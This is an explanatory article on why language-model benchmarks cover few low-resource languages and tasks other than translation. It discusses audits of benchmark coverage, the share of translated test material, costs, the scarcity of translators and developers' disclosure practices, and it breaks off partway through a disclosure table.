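# Why language models are rarely tested in tail languages on anything but translation

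## Tail languages, decoder-only models and benchmarks

A tail language has little digital text. Most of the more than 7,000 languages in use are tail languages, with few web pages, few digitised books and no edition of Wikipedia. Language models learn from digital text, so they tend to work worst in these languages. Researchers rarely test them there, so it is hard to say how much worse they are. Most tests of language models exist in English and at most a few dozen other languages. The tests that do cover tail languages mostly ask a model to translate a sentence or pick its topic from a short list. They leave out reasoning, answering questions, following instructions and refusing dangerous requests.

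### Speakers and text

Tail languages get their name from a graph that ranks the world's languages by how much text each one has. The curve drops steeply after English, then continues as a long, nearly flat tail. No fixed rank marks where the tail begins.

Ranking languages by number of speakers also gives a curve with a tail, which is easy to confuse with the tail in a ranking by amount of text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a translation project at Meta, uses "long-tail languages" in the speaker sense. It cites estimates that slightly less than half of humanity has one of the 20 largest languages as a mother tongue, and that 88% of people speak one of the 200 largest as a first or second language. The amount of text matters more for language models because they learn from text.

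Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and Icelandic about 320,000 (Khanna and Li, 2025, *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*). Yet the cleaned web crawl in *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) has 1.6 million documents in Icelandic and 69,500 in Javanese, or about five for every Icelandic speaker and one for every thousand Javanese speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) similarly opens by comparing Dutch, which has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which has 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. English alone accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026).

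Khanna and Li tried to measure the mismatch across all 7,613 languages in the Ethnologue catalogue. About 27% were above the median for strength in daily life but below the median for presence online. Khanna and Li describe these as languages with millions of speakers, which is an overstatement. The strength score combines the number of speakers with how well parents pass the language on to their children, and a language can score above the median with fewer than a million speakers.

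People may still write a language that has little digital text. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives the examples of Luxembourgish and the Zapotec languages of Mexico, which have a reputation for being unwritten but are increasingly used on social media and in messaging apps. Privacy rules and contracts have reduced researchers' access to such text, so it adds little to the datasets.

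### The six resource classes

The usual scale comes from Joshi and colleagues, who sorted 2,485 languages by how much unlabelled and labelled data each has. They counted Wikipedia pages to estimate unlabelled data, meaning plain text. They counted entries in two dataset catalogues, LDC and ELRA, to estimate labelled data, meaning text to which people have added the answers a model should learn, such as the topic of each sentence.

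| Class | Name | What the languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost no data of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
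| 4 | Underdogs | Much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Large amounts of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Classes 0 to 2 contain 98% of the languages on the scale and about 2.3 billion speakers. Several thousand other languages are not on the scale.

The scale is rough because it counts a dataset once whether it holds a hundred sentences or a million, and its counts date from 2020. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) lists Slovene and Sinhala as examples of class 0, but the cleaned MADLAD-400 corpus has 6.3 million documents in Slovene and about 349,000 in Sinhala, so neither has "almost no data". *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers also disagree on which classes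 are "low-resource". *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of papers that use language models as graders, counts classes 0 to 3 as low-resource, but notes that papers on Basque, a class 4 language, also call it low-resource.

Alastruey and colleagues consider any such definition somewhat arbitrary, and they built theirs to fit translation. They count parallel documents, which are texts (mostly single sentences) paired with their translations. Translation quality shifted clearly at about 1 million of these, and again at about 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one more source. Quality was still good for some languages with fewer than 1,000. The team guesses that these closely resemble a language with plenty of data, and that the model carries over what it learned from that language. So the amount of text predicts a model's performance only on average, and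 finding out how it does in a particular language requires testing it there.

A benchmark with 200 language varieties may cover fewer than 200 languages. A variety is a language in a particular dialect or script. Many datasets identify each entry by a language code plus a script code, so Standard Arabic written in Arabic letters and in Latin letters counts as two entries.

### Encoders, decoders and chatbots

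A language model calculates how probable a piece of text is. Given "the students opened their", an example from *LLMs and Foundation Models* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026), it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. A model's size is usually measured by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Language models come in three designs. An encoder-only model reads a whole text at once and turns it into lists of numbers that represent it, but does not write text. To make it sort news by topic, a researcher adds a small component and trains that component on labelled examples, which do not exist for most tail languages. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the input into numbers, and the decoder uses them to write the output one token at a time. This suits translation, where one text goes in and another comes out. A decoder-only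 model works without a separate encoder, repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens before it and adding it to the text. Most current chatbots use this design.

Developers train a decoder-only model just to predict the next token, but the same model can then translate, summarise, classify and answer questions, as Raschka notes in *Understanding Encoder And Decoder LLMs*. It can attempt any task that fits into a text prompt, and people use it that way. A translation score therefore measures only a small part of what a decoder-only model is used for, whereas translation is the whole job of a dedicated translation system.

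The switch to decoder-only models allowed much larger models, but at first these covered fewer languages. According to *MaLA-500* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the multilingual decoder-only models of the time covered 60 languages or fewer, while the well-known earlier encoder-only models covered around 100.

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Developers usually then train the model on example requests with good responses, which produces an instruction-tuned model that answers the question. A tester can give an instruction-tuned model a task directly, but a base model usually needs few-shot prompting. The tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the case to solve, and the model continues the pattern.

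### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. An item might be a paragraph with a question about it and four possible answers. The most common scoring rule for such items is accuracy, the share that the model gets right.

Accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would get: 25% with four options, 50% with two, about 14% with seven. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, correct for it like this:

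$$\text{new score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance level}}{1 - \text{chance level}}$$

Scores below chance count as 0. An accuracy of 40% with four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The same 40% with seven options becomes 0.30. When a model scores near chance in a language, the test shows that it failed but cannot rank it against other models that also failed. Penedo and colleagues ran into this problem even in larger languages. They tried 197 tests in nine languages, on small models early in training, and kept 84. Many non-English tests were so hard or so awkwardly set up that models scored at random.

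Some tasks, such as writing a letter or giving advice, have no fixed right answer. Speakers of the language can grade the results, but researchers increasingly use an LLM judge instead, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge may itself handle the language poorly.

If a benchmark's Lao questions are easier than its Yoruba ones, a higher score in Lao doesn't show that a model is better at Lao. The standard remedy is a parallel test set, which has the same content in every language. Researchers usually make one by translating from English, which can leave translationese, unnatural wording that no native speaker would choose. Items written by speakers in their own language avoid this problem, but their scores aren't directly comparable across languages. Any test can also be contaminated, meaning that its items, or translations of them, appear in a model's training data,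 so the score may reflect memory instead of ability. This risk is particularly awkward in tail languages, because for many of them the Bible is both a large part of the available text and the easiest source for a test.

### The position in 2023

To build MADLAD-400, a general corpus of web text that reached well into the tail, Kudugunta and colleagues at Google took every Common Crawl snapshot up to August 2022 and ran a program that labelled each document as one of 498 languages. They then looked at a sample of 20 documents per language. They did not speak most of the languages, so they judged by what they could see and sometimes searched the web for a sentence to find its source. They dropped 79 languages, mostly because the text was largely noise or there was too little of it.

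That left 419 languages and about 3 trillion tokens, very unevenly spread. English has 1.8 billion documents in the clean version, while half of the languages have fewer than 2,000 each. The text in the tail is also narrow. The samples for 141 of the 498 languages contained a significant amount of Bible text.

The team trained a decoder-only base model with 8 billion parameters on this corpus, using no paired translations. They also trained encoder-decoder translation models with up to 10.7 billion parameters, which did learn from paired sentences. They tested all of these models on translation.

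The decoder-only model was tested with few-shot prompting. Each example in the prompt gave the name of one language and a sentence in it, then the name of another language and the translation. The prompt ended with a sentence whose translation was missing. On FLORES-200, a translation benchmark in about 200 language varieties, the model's average chrF score for translation into and out of English was 9.6 with no examples, 35.5 with one and 38.2 with ten. chrF measures overlap in short strings of characters with a human translation, from 0 to 100. The largest of the translation models scored 51.1.

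On an in-house test set of 38 languages, the decoder-only model did much worse. With ten examples, it scored 28.4 when translating into English but only 9.4 when translating out of it. So it could get some meaning from text in languages it could barely write. The experiment did not test whether it understood enough to answer a question about a paragraph or follow an instruction.

In their limitations section, Kudugunta and colleagues report that they could find evaluation sets for only 204 of the 419 languages. The other 215 had no test, not even for translation. They acknowledge that researchers often evaluate decoder-only models on other tasks, but they left this to future work because "most available benchmarks cover only 30-50 languages", most of them not tail languages. They could have run those benchmarks on the larger languages in the corpus, but they would have learned little about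 the languages they had built it for.

The figure of 30 to 50 is a passing remark, not based on a list of benchmarks. Other teams had the same problem. A few months later, Lin and colleagues adapted a decoder-only model to 534 languages and wanted to test it in as many as possible. Apart from measuring how well the model predicted held-out text, they had two tests with broad enough coverage. One asked for the topic of a news sentence, in 177 languages. The other asked for the topic of a Bible verse, in 351 languages, with labels such as "Sin", "Grace" and "Violence". They explain that they used the Bible test because they lacked multilingual benchmarks closer to real use. Their model averaged 49% on it, while guessing among the six labels would score about 17%. This shows that the model picks up something of what a verse is about, but it is very little evidence of whether a speaker of the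 language could use the model for anything.

Both papers describe the situation in 2023 and at the start of 2024. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted 219 languages across 51 benchmarks, but found that low-resource languages are typically tested on only one to three tasks.

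## How many languages and tasks existing benchmarks cover

Counts of languages with a benchmark range from fewer than 30 to more than 1,500, depending on what one includes. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the low figure, which covers only languages that comprehensive tests have in common and excludes tests that rely on machine translation. The high figure is the number of languages in a single test, Taxi1500, which involves classifying Bible verses by topic. Two large audits of benchmarks describe much of the coverage between these extremes. One counted datasets in each language and the other counted papers, and they at first appear to disagree on how much of the material comes from translation.

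### Counting datasets in each language

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, by a team at Microsoft Research India, counts 219 languages in 51 benchmarks. The team found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and community repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the datasets and languages from each benchmark's paper and recorded whether each dataset's content came from translation, whether native speakers had labelled it, and whether it reflected the local culture. Reviewers then checked these entries against the papers.

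Of the 51 benchmarks, 22 are suites that bundle existing datasets, so the same dataset can appear in several of them. The team counted each dataset once and used pairs of one dataset and one language as its basic unit, so a dataset in ten languages gives ten pairs. The 242 datasets give about 2,400 pairs, or 11 per language on average, but very few languages are near the average. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, while 48 languages appear in only one. If a model does well in one of those 48, nobody can check the result against a second dataset in the collection.

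Those 48 languages are 22% of the 219, but the October 2026 version of *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* gives the share as 37%, and as 36% in its abstract and discussion. The error seems to come from a change of unit. The April 2026 draft had 82 languages (37%) in only one *benchmark*, and a chart with 48 languages (22%) in only one *dataset*. The later version changed the sentence from benchmarks to datasets and updated the number of languages, but kept the old percentage. Both counts can be right, because a language that appears in only one benchmark may have several datasets there. The shares to quote are therefore 22% for datasets and 37% for benchmarks.

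The total of 219 also undercounts the languages that have any test, because the list of 51 benchmarks omits Taxi1500 and *SIB-200* (2023), which tests topic classification of sentences in more than 200 languages and dialects. Including them would raise the total, but it would add only topic classification, which tail languages already have more of than most other tasks.

### Regions and scripts

Among the languages the audit lists, coverage differs by region. The last column below gives the average number of pairs per language.

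| Region | Languages | Dataset-language pairs | Datasets per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 9 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 15 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 10 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 9 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 2 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 7 |
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 22 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The team describes Oceania, the Americas and Central Asia as near zero. This is too harsh for Central Asia, whose nine languages have about seven datasets each, but fairer for the other two regions. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and only two are on the list. Part of the gap arises because the team left out SIB-200, which covers languages of Oceania and the Americas. Models often score lowest on it in languages from those regions, Africa and Southeast Asia. But SIB-200 only tests topic classification,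 so including it would add little to what is known about models in those languages.

Africa's large total depends on a few projects. The Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, has 39 languages on the list, second only to Indo-European with 83. Nearly all 39 are there because researchers built benchmarks specifically for Africa. Families without such projects have very few languages on the list: three Austroasiatic, three Tai-Kadai and two Quechuan.

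Of the 219 languages, 118 use Latin script, 16 Arabic, 14 Devanagari and 13 Cyrillic. The Ethiopic and Myanmar scripts have two languages each. The audit reports that Latin script covers 65% of all the languages, but that share appears to count only languages in the 15 most common scripts. Out of all 219, it would be 54%. A model may split text in an unfamiliar script into many more tokens, or make more mistakes when writing it, and tests that are mostly in Latin and Devanagari can't show this.

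### Tasks in each resource class

Most of the languages in the audit are in the tail. Classes 0 and 1 on the scale of Joshi and colleagues supply 143 of the 219 languages, or 65%, while class 5 supplies 10. (Joshi and colleagues had seven languages in class 5.) But tail languages have tests in far fewer kinds of task. When the team sorts the pairs into about 15 kinds, the 10 languages of class 5 have tests in a median of 14, while the 160 languages of classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three.

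The mix of tasks differs as well. The table gives the share of each class's pairs that goes to a task.

| Task | Class 0 (67 languages, 177 pairs) | Class 5 (10 languages, 359 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 29% | 8% |
| Sentiment and other classification | 25% | 8% |
| Reading comprehension | 8% | 4% |
| Other question answering | 6% | 8% |
| Knowledge questions | 3% | 4% |
| Maths and reasoning | 2% | 11% |
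| Coding | 1% | 8% |
| Instruction following | 1% | 9% |
| Safety and toxicity | 1% | 7% |

Translation and classification make up 54% of existing benchmarks for class 0, the languages with the fewest resources. Translation's share falls as resources grow, from 29% in class 0 to 18%, 16%, 14%, 9% and 8% in classes 1 to 5.

The percentages understate the gap, because class 0 has half as many pairs as class 5 and nearly seven times as many languages. Maths and reasoning make up 2% of the 177 pairs in class 0, which is three or four pairs, so at least 63 of its 67 languages have no maths or reasoning test in the collection. In class 5 they make up 11% of 359 pairs, which is about 39, or roughly four per language. Coding, instruction following and safety each have one or two pairs in all of class 0.

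"One to three tasks" is a fair description of class 0, whose 67 languages average fewer than three datasets each. It fits the other low-resource languages less well, since class 1 averages about eight datasets and class 2 about 20, more than class 3. The audit also describes the 160 languages as typically tested "in a single benchmark", which is doubtful because only 82 languages appear in a single benchmark. Even if all of them belonged to classes 0 to 2, they would be barely half of the 160.

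*Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022) found that most tasks in multilingual benchmarks had fewer than 20 languages, with a median of 11, while common multilingual models supported 100. Swahili, a class 2 language, was the best covered language in classes 0 to 2, yet it appeared in only 5 of 18 benchmarks. By 2026 it was in at least 19 datasets, and the Microsoft team lists it among the high-resource languages. The two counts use different units, so they don't measure growth exactly, but Swahili is clearly no longer neglected in benchmarking. Most tail languages have had no comparable increase in coverage.

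Developers also leave many of the existing tests unused. The Microsoft team reviewed the published reports on 23 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that eight included no multilingual results. The three most popular multilingual tests were FLORES-200 for translation, MGSM for maths and INCLUDE for regional knowledge, and each appeared in only four reports. Suites for African languages, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench, hardly appeared.

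### How much of the material comes from translation

The Microsoft team counts 56% of dataset-language pairs as translated from English, 36% as natively written and 8% as partly adapted. The older audit, *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite, with 61.4% of benchmarks involving no translation. Human translators produced 13.2%, and the machine translation tools it lists together account for about 19%.

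Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on a larger scale. They started from 370,000 papers on language processing from 2021 to 2024 and used a small language model to screen the abstracts for relevance. After a manual review, they kept 2,024 papers. Three team members recorded by hand the languages, task, size, source and translation method for each one. The collection excludes benchmarks in English alone, yet English is the most common language in it, with nearly 1,000 appearances.

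The disagreement arises mainly because Wu and colleagues count papers, so a paper that presents a Korean exam counts as much as one that translates a test into 100 languages. Counting pairs gives the second paper 100 times the weight.

Translated datasets can be a minority of datasets but make up most dataset-language pairs if each covers more languages. Suppose researchers publish five datasets. Speakers write three from scratch in four languages each, and translators produce the other two from English in eight languages each. Then 60% of the datasets involve no translation. But the three native datasets give 12 pairs and the two translated ones give 16, so 57% of the pairs are translations. The real figures are 61.4% and 56%.

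Of the 242 datasets in the 2026 audit, 128 (53%) are original, 85 (35%) are translated from English, and the rest are adapted or mixed. If each dataset is counted once for every language it covers, the original share drops to 36% and the translated share rises to 56%. This works out to an average of about 16 languages per translated dataset and about seven per original one. Translated datasets cover more languages because translating an existing test into another language is cheaper than writing a new one.

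A second reason is that Wu and colleagues deliberately left out machine translation datasets. In those, the text on one side is a translation by design, and a single dataset can cover 200 languages. They make up about 15% of the pairs in the 2026 audit. Even if all those pairs counted as translated, removing them would only lower the translated share from 56% to about 48%, so leaving them out explains less than the choice of unit does. The collections also differ because the Microsoft team looked for multilingual benchmarks, while Wu and colleagues also included papers on a single language other than English.

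Counting papers shows what researchers do, while counting pairs shows what a test in a particular language is likely to consist of. By the second measure, tail languages fare worse than the average. The natively written share is about 20% in class 0, compared with about 40% in class 5.

The audit's distinction between native and translated content is not always firm, though. The Microsoft team reports the highest share of native content for Sub-Saharan Africa and lists IrokoBench among the datasets created from scratch. Issaka and colleagues describe IrokoBench as adaptations of three well-known benchmarks. *MEXA* (2024), a method for estimating how well models handle different languages, lists AfriXNLI, which is part of IrokoBench, among datasets translated by people or verified by native speakers. If the team counted IrokoBench as native, its figure for Sub-Saharan Africa is somewhat too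 high.

The two audits agree where they both cover tasks. Text classification was the most common task in Wu and colleagues' collection in every year from 2021 to 2024, although question answering and reading comprehension grew quickly after chatbots became popular. About two thirds of the papers test only whether a system can choose a label or an answer, fewer than a quarter test only whether it can write text, and a tenth test both.

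### Languages that several tests share

According to Issaka and colleagues, comprehensive benchmarks without machine translation exist for "fewer than 30 overlapping languages". The figure makes sense only as a count of languages that several tests share, which shrinks quickly as more tests are compared. Their abstract omits "overlapping", so the claim there reads as if only 30 languages had any decent test. *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a human-translated reading comprehension test in 122 language varieties.

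The table adds four well-known tests one at a time, using the language lists in an online index, Gurgurov (2026), *Multilingual NLP Benchmarks*. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In XCOPA it identifies the cause or effect of an event, in MGSM it solves school maths problems, and in MLQA it answers questions about a passage.

| Test added | Its languages | Languages in every test so far | Languages in at least one test so far |
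|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| XCOPA | 11 | 5 | 21 |
| MGSM | 10 | 3 | 24 |
| MLQA | 7 | 1 | 24 |

Adding XCOPA leaves Chinese, Swahili, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese as the shared languages. MGSM lacks Turkish and Vietnamese, and MLQA lacks Swahili and Thai, so the four tests share only Chinese, plus English if one counts the English originals of XCOPA and MGSM. In total, 24 languages appear in at least one of the four tests. Adding another test cannot increase the number of shared languages, which can never exceed the number in the test with the fewest languages.

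The figure of 30 languages depends on which tests are counted, and Issaka and colleagues do not say which ones they used. Their sentence cites eight works without listing the languages. Three of the eight introduced English-only tests: GSM8K for maths, HellaSwag for common sense and TruthfulQA for truthfulness. The figure also cannot be the number of languages shared by all nine tests in their own experiments, because there are none. One of the nine is MLQA, which covers seven languages, and two others come from IrokoBench, which covers 16 low-resource African languages that are not in MLQA. The figure is therefore best taken as a rough estimate. Their claim that more than 98% of the world's languages go unmeasured is also rough, since 30 languages out of 7,000 would leave 99.6% unmeasured, and 98% corresponds to about 140 languages with a test.

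A researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons worse than it reads in Yoruba needs tests of both skills in Yoruba. Averages across languages can mislead when the tests cover different languages. If the maths test covers ten mostly large languages and the reading test covers 122, a model's average may be higher in maths because the maths test leaves out the languages in which the model is weak.

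### The main tests and the figure of 30 to 50

The tests below come up most often in discussions of coverage. Most of the language counts come from Gurgurov's index, and the years are those of first release. FLORES-200 has been updated as FLORES+, which *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes as offering data for translating English into more than 200 languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) is a public, automatically updated leaderboard that runs models on several existing datasets.

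| Test | Year | Languages or varieties | Task | How made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi1500 | 2023 | More than 1,500 | Topic of a Bible verse | Labels added to existing Bible translations |
| *SIB-200* | 2023 | 205 | Topic of a sentence | Labels added to FLORES-200 |
| FLORES-200 | 2022 | About 200 | Translation | Professional translation from English |
| *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* | 2025 | Up to 200 | Translation, questions, maths, reasoning | Existing datasets combined |
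| Belebele | 2023 | 122 | Reading comprehension | Questions on FLORES-200 passages, human translation |
| INCLUDE | 2024 | 44 | Regional and exam knowledge | Questions from local exams |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 42 | School and university knowledge | Translation from English, fully human-made or corrected in a 15-language version |
| TruthfulQA (multilingual) | 2023 | 31 | Truthfulness | Machine translation |
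| HellaSwag (multilingual) | 2023 | 30 | Common sense | Machine translation |
| MMLU-ProX | 2025 | 29 | Advanced knowledge and reasoning | Translation with expert checks |
| IrokoBench | 2024 | 16 | Maths, knowledge, inference | Adaptation of English tests |
| XNLI | 2018 | 15 | Inference | Professional translation |
| TyDi QA | 2020 | 11 | Question answering | Questions written by speakers |
| XCOPA | 2020 | 11 | Cause and effect | Human translation |
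| MGSM | 2022 | 10 | School maths | Human translation |

The index omits some recent benchmarks that cover many languages, such as Global PIQA for common sense and MultiWikiQA for reading comprehension, so the table somewhat understates how many languages the broadest current benchmarks cover.

Kudugunta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most benchmarks cover 30 to 50 languages. That is still true of knowledge tests. INCLUDE and Global MMLU, both newer, cover 44 and 42 languages. The range was too high for maths and reasoning tests. MGSM, XCOPA and XNLI each cover 15 languages or fewer, and MMLU-ProX, released in 2025, covers 29. IrokoBench covers 16, but it matters more for tail languages than that number suggests, because its languages are low-resource ones that larger tests of knowledge and reasoning often skip.

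For reading comprehension and topic classification, the figure was already going out of date when Kudugunta and colleagues wrote it, because Taxi1500, Belebele and SIB-200 all came out within a few months of MADLAD-400. All three reuse text that already existed in many languages. Taxi1500 uses Bible verses, and the other two use FLORES-200. A language outside FLORES-200 is therefore in neither Belebele nor SIB-200, and may well have no test in the table except Taxi1500. Belebele also leaves out about 80 of the roughly 200 languages in FLORES-200. In 2024 *MEXA* listed the benchmarks with the widest coverage and still found too few highly multilingual ones for understanding and for writing text.

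Machine translation offers a way past these limits. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) found that multilingual models had never been evaluated on any task in most of the languages in their training data. Its remedy was to machine-translate existing tests into 198 languages. Counting such tests removes the limit of 30 to 50 languages for almost any task with a fixed answer, at least in languages that a translation system supports. If they are excluded, the limit still holds for most tests of knowledge or reasoning.

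## Why most benchmarks stop at a few dozen languages

Anyone building a knowledge or reasoning test in 200 languages has to pay for the work in each one, find people who know both the language and the subject, and decide which answers count as correct where spelling isn't standardized. Most projects cover far fewer languages. The companies that could afford to cover more have little reason to, because they can release a model without publishing any scores in tail languages.

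### The price of 200 languages

The cost of translating tests by hand is a product of five numbers:

$$\text{cost} = \text{items} \times \text{words per item} \times \text{price per word} \times \text{languages} \times \text{tasks}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 items of 60 words each, roughly the length of a short question with four options. Covering one task in one language then means translating 60,000 words. Class 5 languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, so giving 200 languages the same coverage means translating 168 million words. Prices differ a lot between languages, and the table uses 10 US cents a word only as an illustration. The last column uses the much lower price that Wu and colleagues assume, 10 cents for a whole example.

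| Scope | Words | At 10 cents a word | At 10 cents an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 language | 60,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| 1 task, 40 languages | 2.4 million | $240,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 task, 200 languages | 12 million | $1.2 million | $20,000 |
| 14 tasks, 200 languages | 168 million | $16.8 million | $280,000 |

Wu and colleagues estimated that the benchmarks in their collection cost more than $11 million from 2021 to 2024, assuming ten cents per example. For a 60-word item, that is a sixth of a cent per word, which a professional translator would be unlikely to accept. The estimate implies over 110 million examples, or about 54,000 per paper, and most of them must come from very large datasets. In 2021 and 2024 alone, 408 datasets had more than 100,000 examples each, or at least 40 million in total. People rarely write or translate that many items by hand. Ten cents may be a fair price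 for marking a social media post as positive or negative, but it is a poor guide to the cost of writing or translating a reasoning question in Yoruba.

Adding languages brings no discount. Writers compose the English questions once, but a finished Lao translation is no help to the person translating into Yoruba. Designers can save money by using fewer items, at a cost in precision. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ items, the 95% margin of error is about

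$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 items and 10 points with 100. The smaller test costs a tenth as much, but it can't reliably distinguish a model that scores 48% from one that scores 55%.

The number of speakers also matters to funders. On Joshi and colleagues' scale, class 3 languages average about 39 million speakers and class 0 languages fewer than half a million, but a test costs about the same in either. A funder who wants to reach as many people as possible will start with the larger languages, and has a decent argument for stopping after a few dozen.

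### Too few translators and checkers

Money doesn't help much when a language has too few translators. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) describes making human-translated tests for hundreds of languages as "costly, time-consuming, and sometimes impossible", and points to a scarcity of professional annotators. In the example above, a translator who manages 2,000 words a day would need 30 working days for one task and 420 for all 14, more than a year and a half of full-time work. Swahili has enough translators to share this work, unlike a language with only two or three professional translators.

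Translating a chemistry question requires understanding the chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that testing whether models help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks requires people with deep expertise in the field and native fluency in each test language. The Forum accepts that no programme can cover 7,000 languages at full depth, and suggests full tests for a set of high-priority languages, basic ones for some others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages.

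A careful project also needs a second speaker to catch the first one's mistakes. When two people label the same items independently, the team can measure how often they agree, which helps show whether the questions have clear answers. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) assesses each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset with a good general description may still include a language whose items were machine-translated and checked by one person, and an agreement figure for the whole dataset would hide this. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not count how often it happens.

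Counting cases among benchmarks would be difficult because few teams document who did the work. Of the 51 benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, only 8 include details such as where the annotators were from or how educated they were, and 17 include information on pay. Researchers created most of the datasets, while community volunteers and paid crowdworkers created a small minority. Native speakers labelled about half of the dataset-language pairs in South and Central Asia, and the share was lowest in the Americas.

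When speakers are hard to find, some projects work without them, as MADLAD-400 did with its text samples. Others, such as Global PIQA, rely on volunteers.

Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with India's community health workers as experts for Samiksha, a set of tests on health questions. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains that these workers could tell the developers which terms people use and how long they like an answer to be. But a team that wants the same thing for another country has to find another group of experts there. This is probably one reason the datasets that best reflect local culture also cover the fewest languages.

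Existing data is rarely suitable for extending benchmarks to more languages. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, organisations that collect language data, such as questions and answers about maternal and newborn health, typically do so for their own purposes. Even when they share the data, they usually haven't checked it well enough for others to use.

### Languages without a settled spelling

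Many tests score a written answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The strictest rule is exact match, which gives a point only if the two are identical. If the reference is "colour" and the model writes "color", exact match gives 0. A simplified version of chrF gives partial credit by counting shared pairs of letters. "Color" contains four pairs (co, ol, lo, or) and "colour" contains five (co, ol, lo, ou, ur). They share three, which is 3/4 of the pairs in the answer and 3/5 of those in the reference. The harmonic mean, the usual way to combine these fractions, gives a score of 0.67.

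Few English words have more than one accepted spelling, and dictionaries list the variants. In a language with no standard spelling, most words in a sentence may have variants. If each word in a ten-word answer has two acceptable spellings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 correct ways to write it, too many to list as reference answers.

A difference in script is worse. Serbian is not a tail language, but its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so "water" can be "voda" or "вода". Computers store the Latin and Cyrillic "o" and "a" as different characters even though they look alike, so the two spellings have no characters in common, and a correct answer in the other script scores 0 under both rules. The Microsoft team warns that most of the common scoring rules come from work on English and can be poor guides to quality in languages with non-standard spelling or words that take many endings.

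Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem in the answers, since the model only has to pick an option. But the question writer still has to choose a dialect, a script and a spelling, and speakers who use a different one may find the question odd or hard to read. A team could write a version for each combination, but three dialects and two scripts would mean six versions, raising the cost of one task in one language from $6,000 to $36,000.

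Variation in dialect, script and spelling probably limits the number of languages in a benchmark less than cost and staffing do. FLORES-200 has separate entries for many dialects and scripts and still covers about 200 languages. Unsettled spelling has more effect on the type of test people build, because it is a reason to prefer tasks answered by picking a label or an option over tasks answered by writing a sentence.

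### Scores that developers don't publish

Cost doesn't explain why the largest developers also stop at a few dozen languages. At 10 cents a word, 14 tasks in 200 languages would cost $16.8 million. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies and governments announced more than $200 billion of AI investment at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. That is about 12,000 times as much.

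In its review of 23 recent models, the Microsoft team also scored how much developers disclose in technical reports, model cards (fact sheets that accompany a model) and blog posts. Fifteen of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and eight were closed. Each model got one point for each of five disclosures: which languages were in the training data, the results of any multilingual test, which languages were tested, a method for detecting contamination, and the results of that method.

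| | Open-weight models (15) | Closed models (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the languages in the training data | 60% | 0% |
| List the languages tested | 73% | 12% |
| Report contamination results | 20% | 0% |
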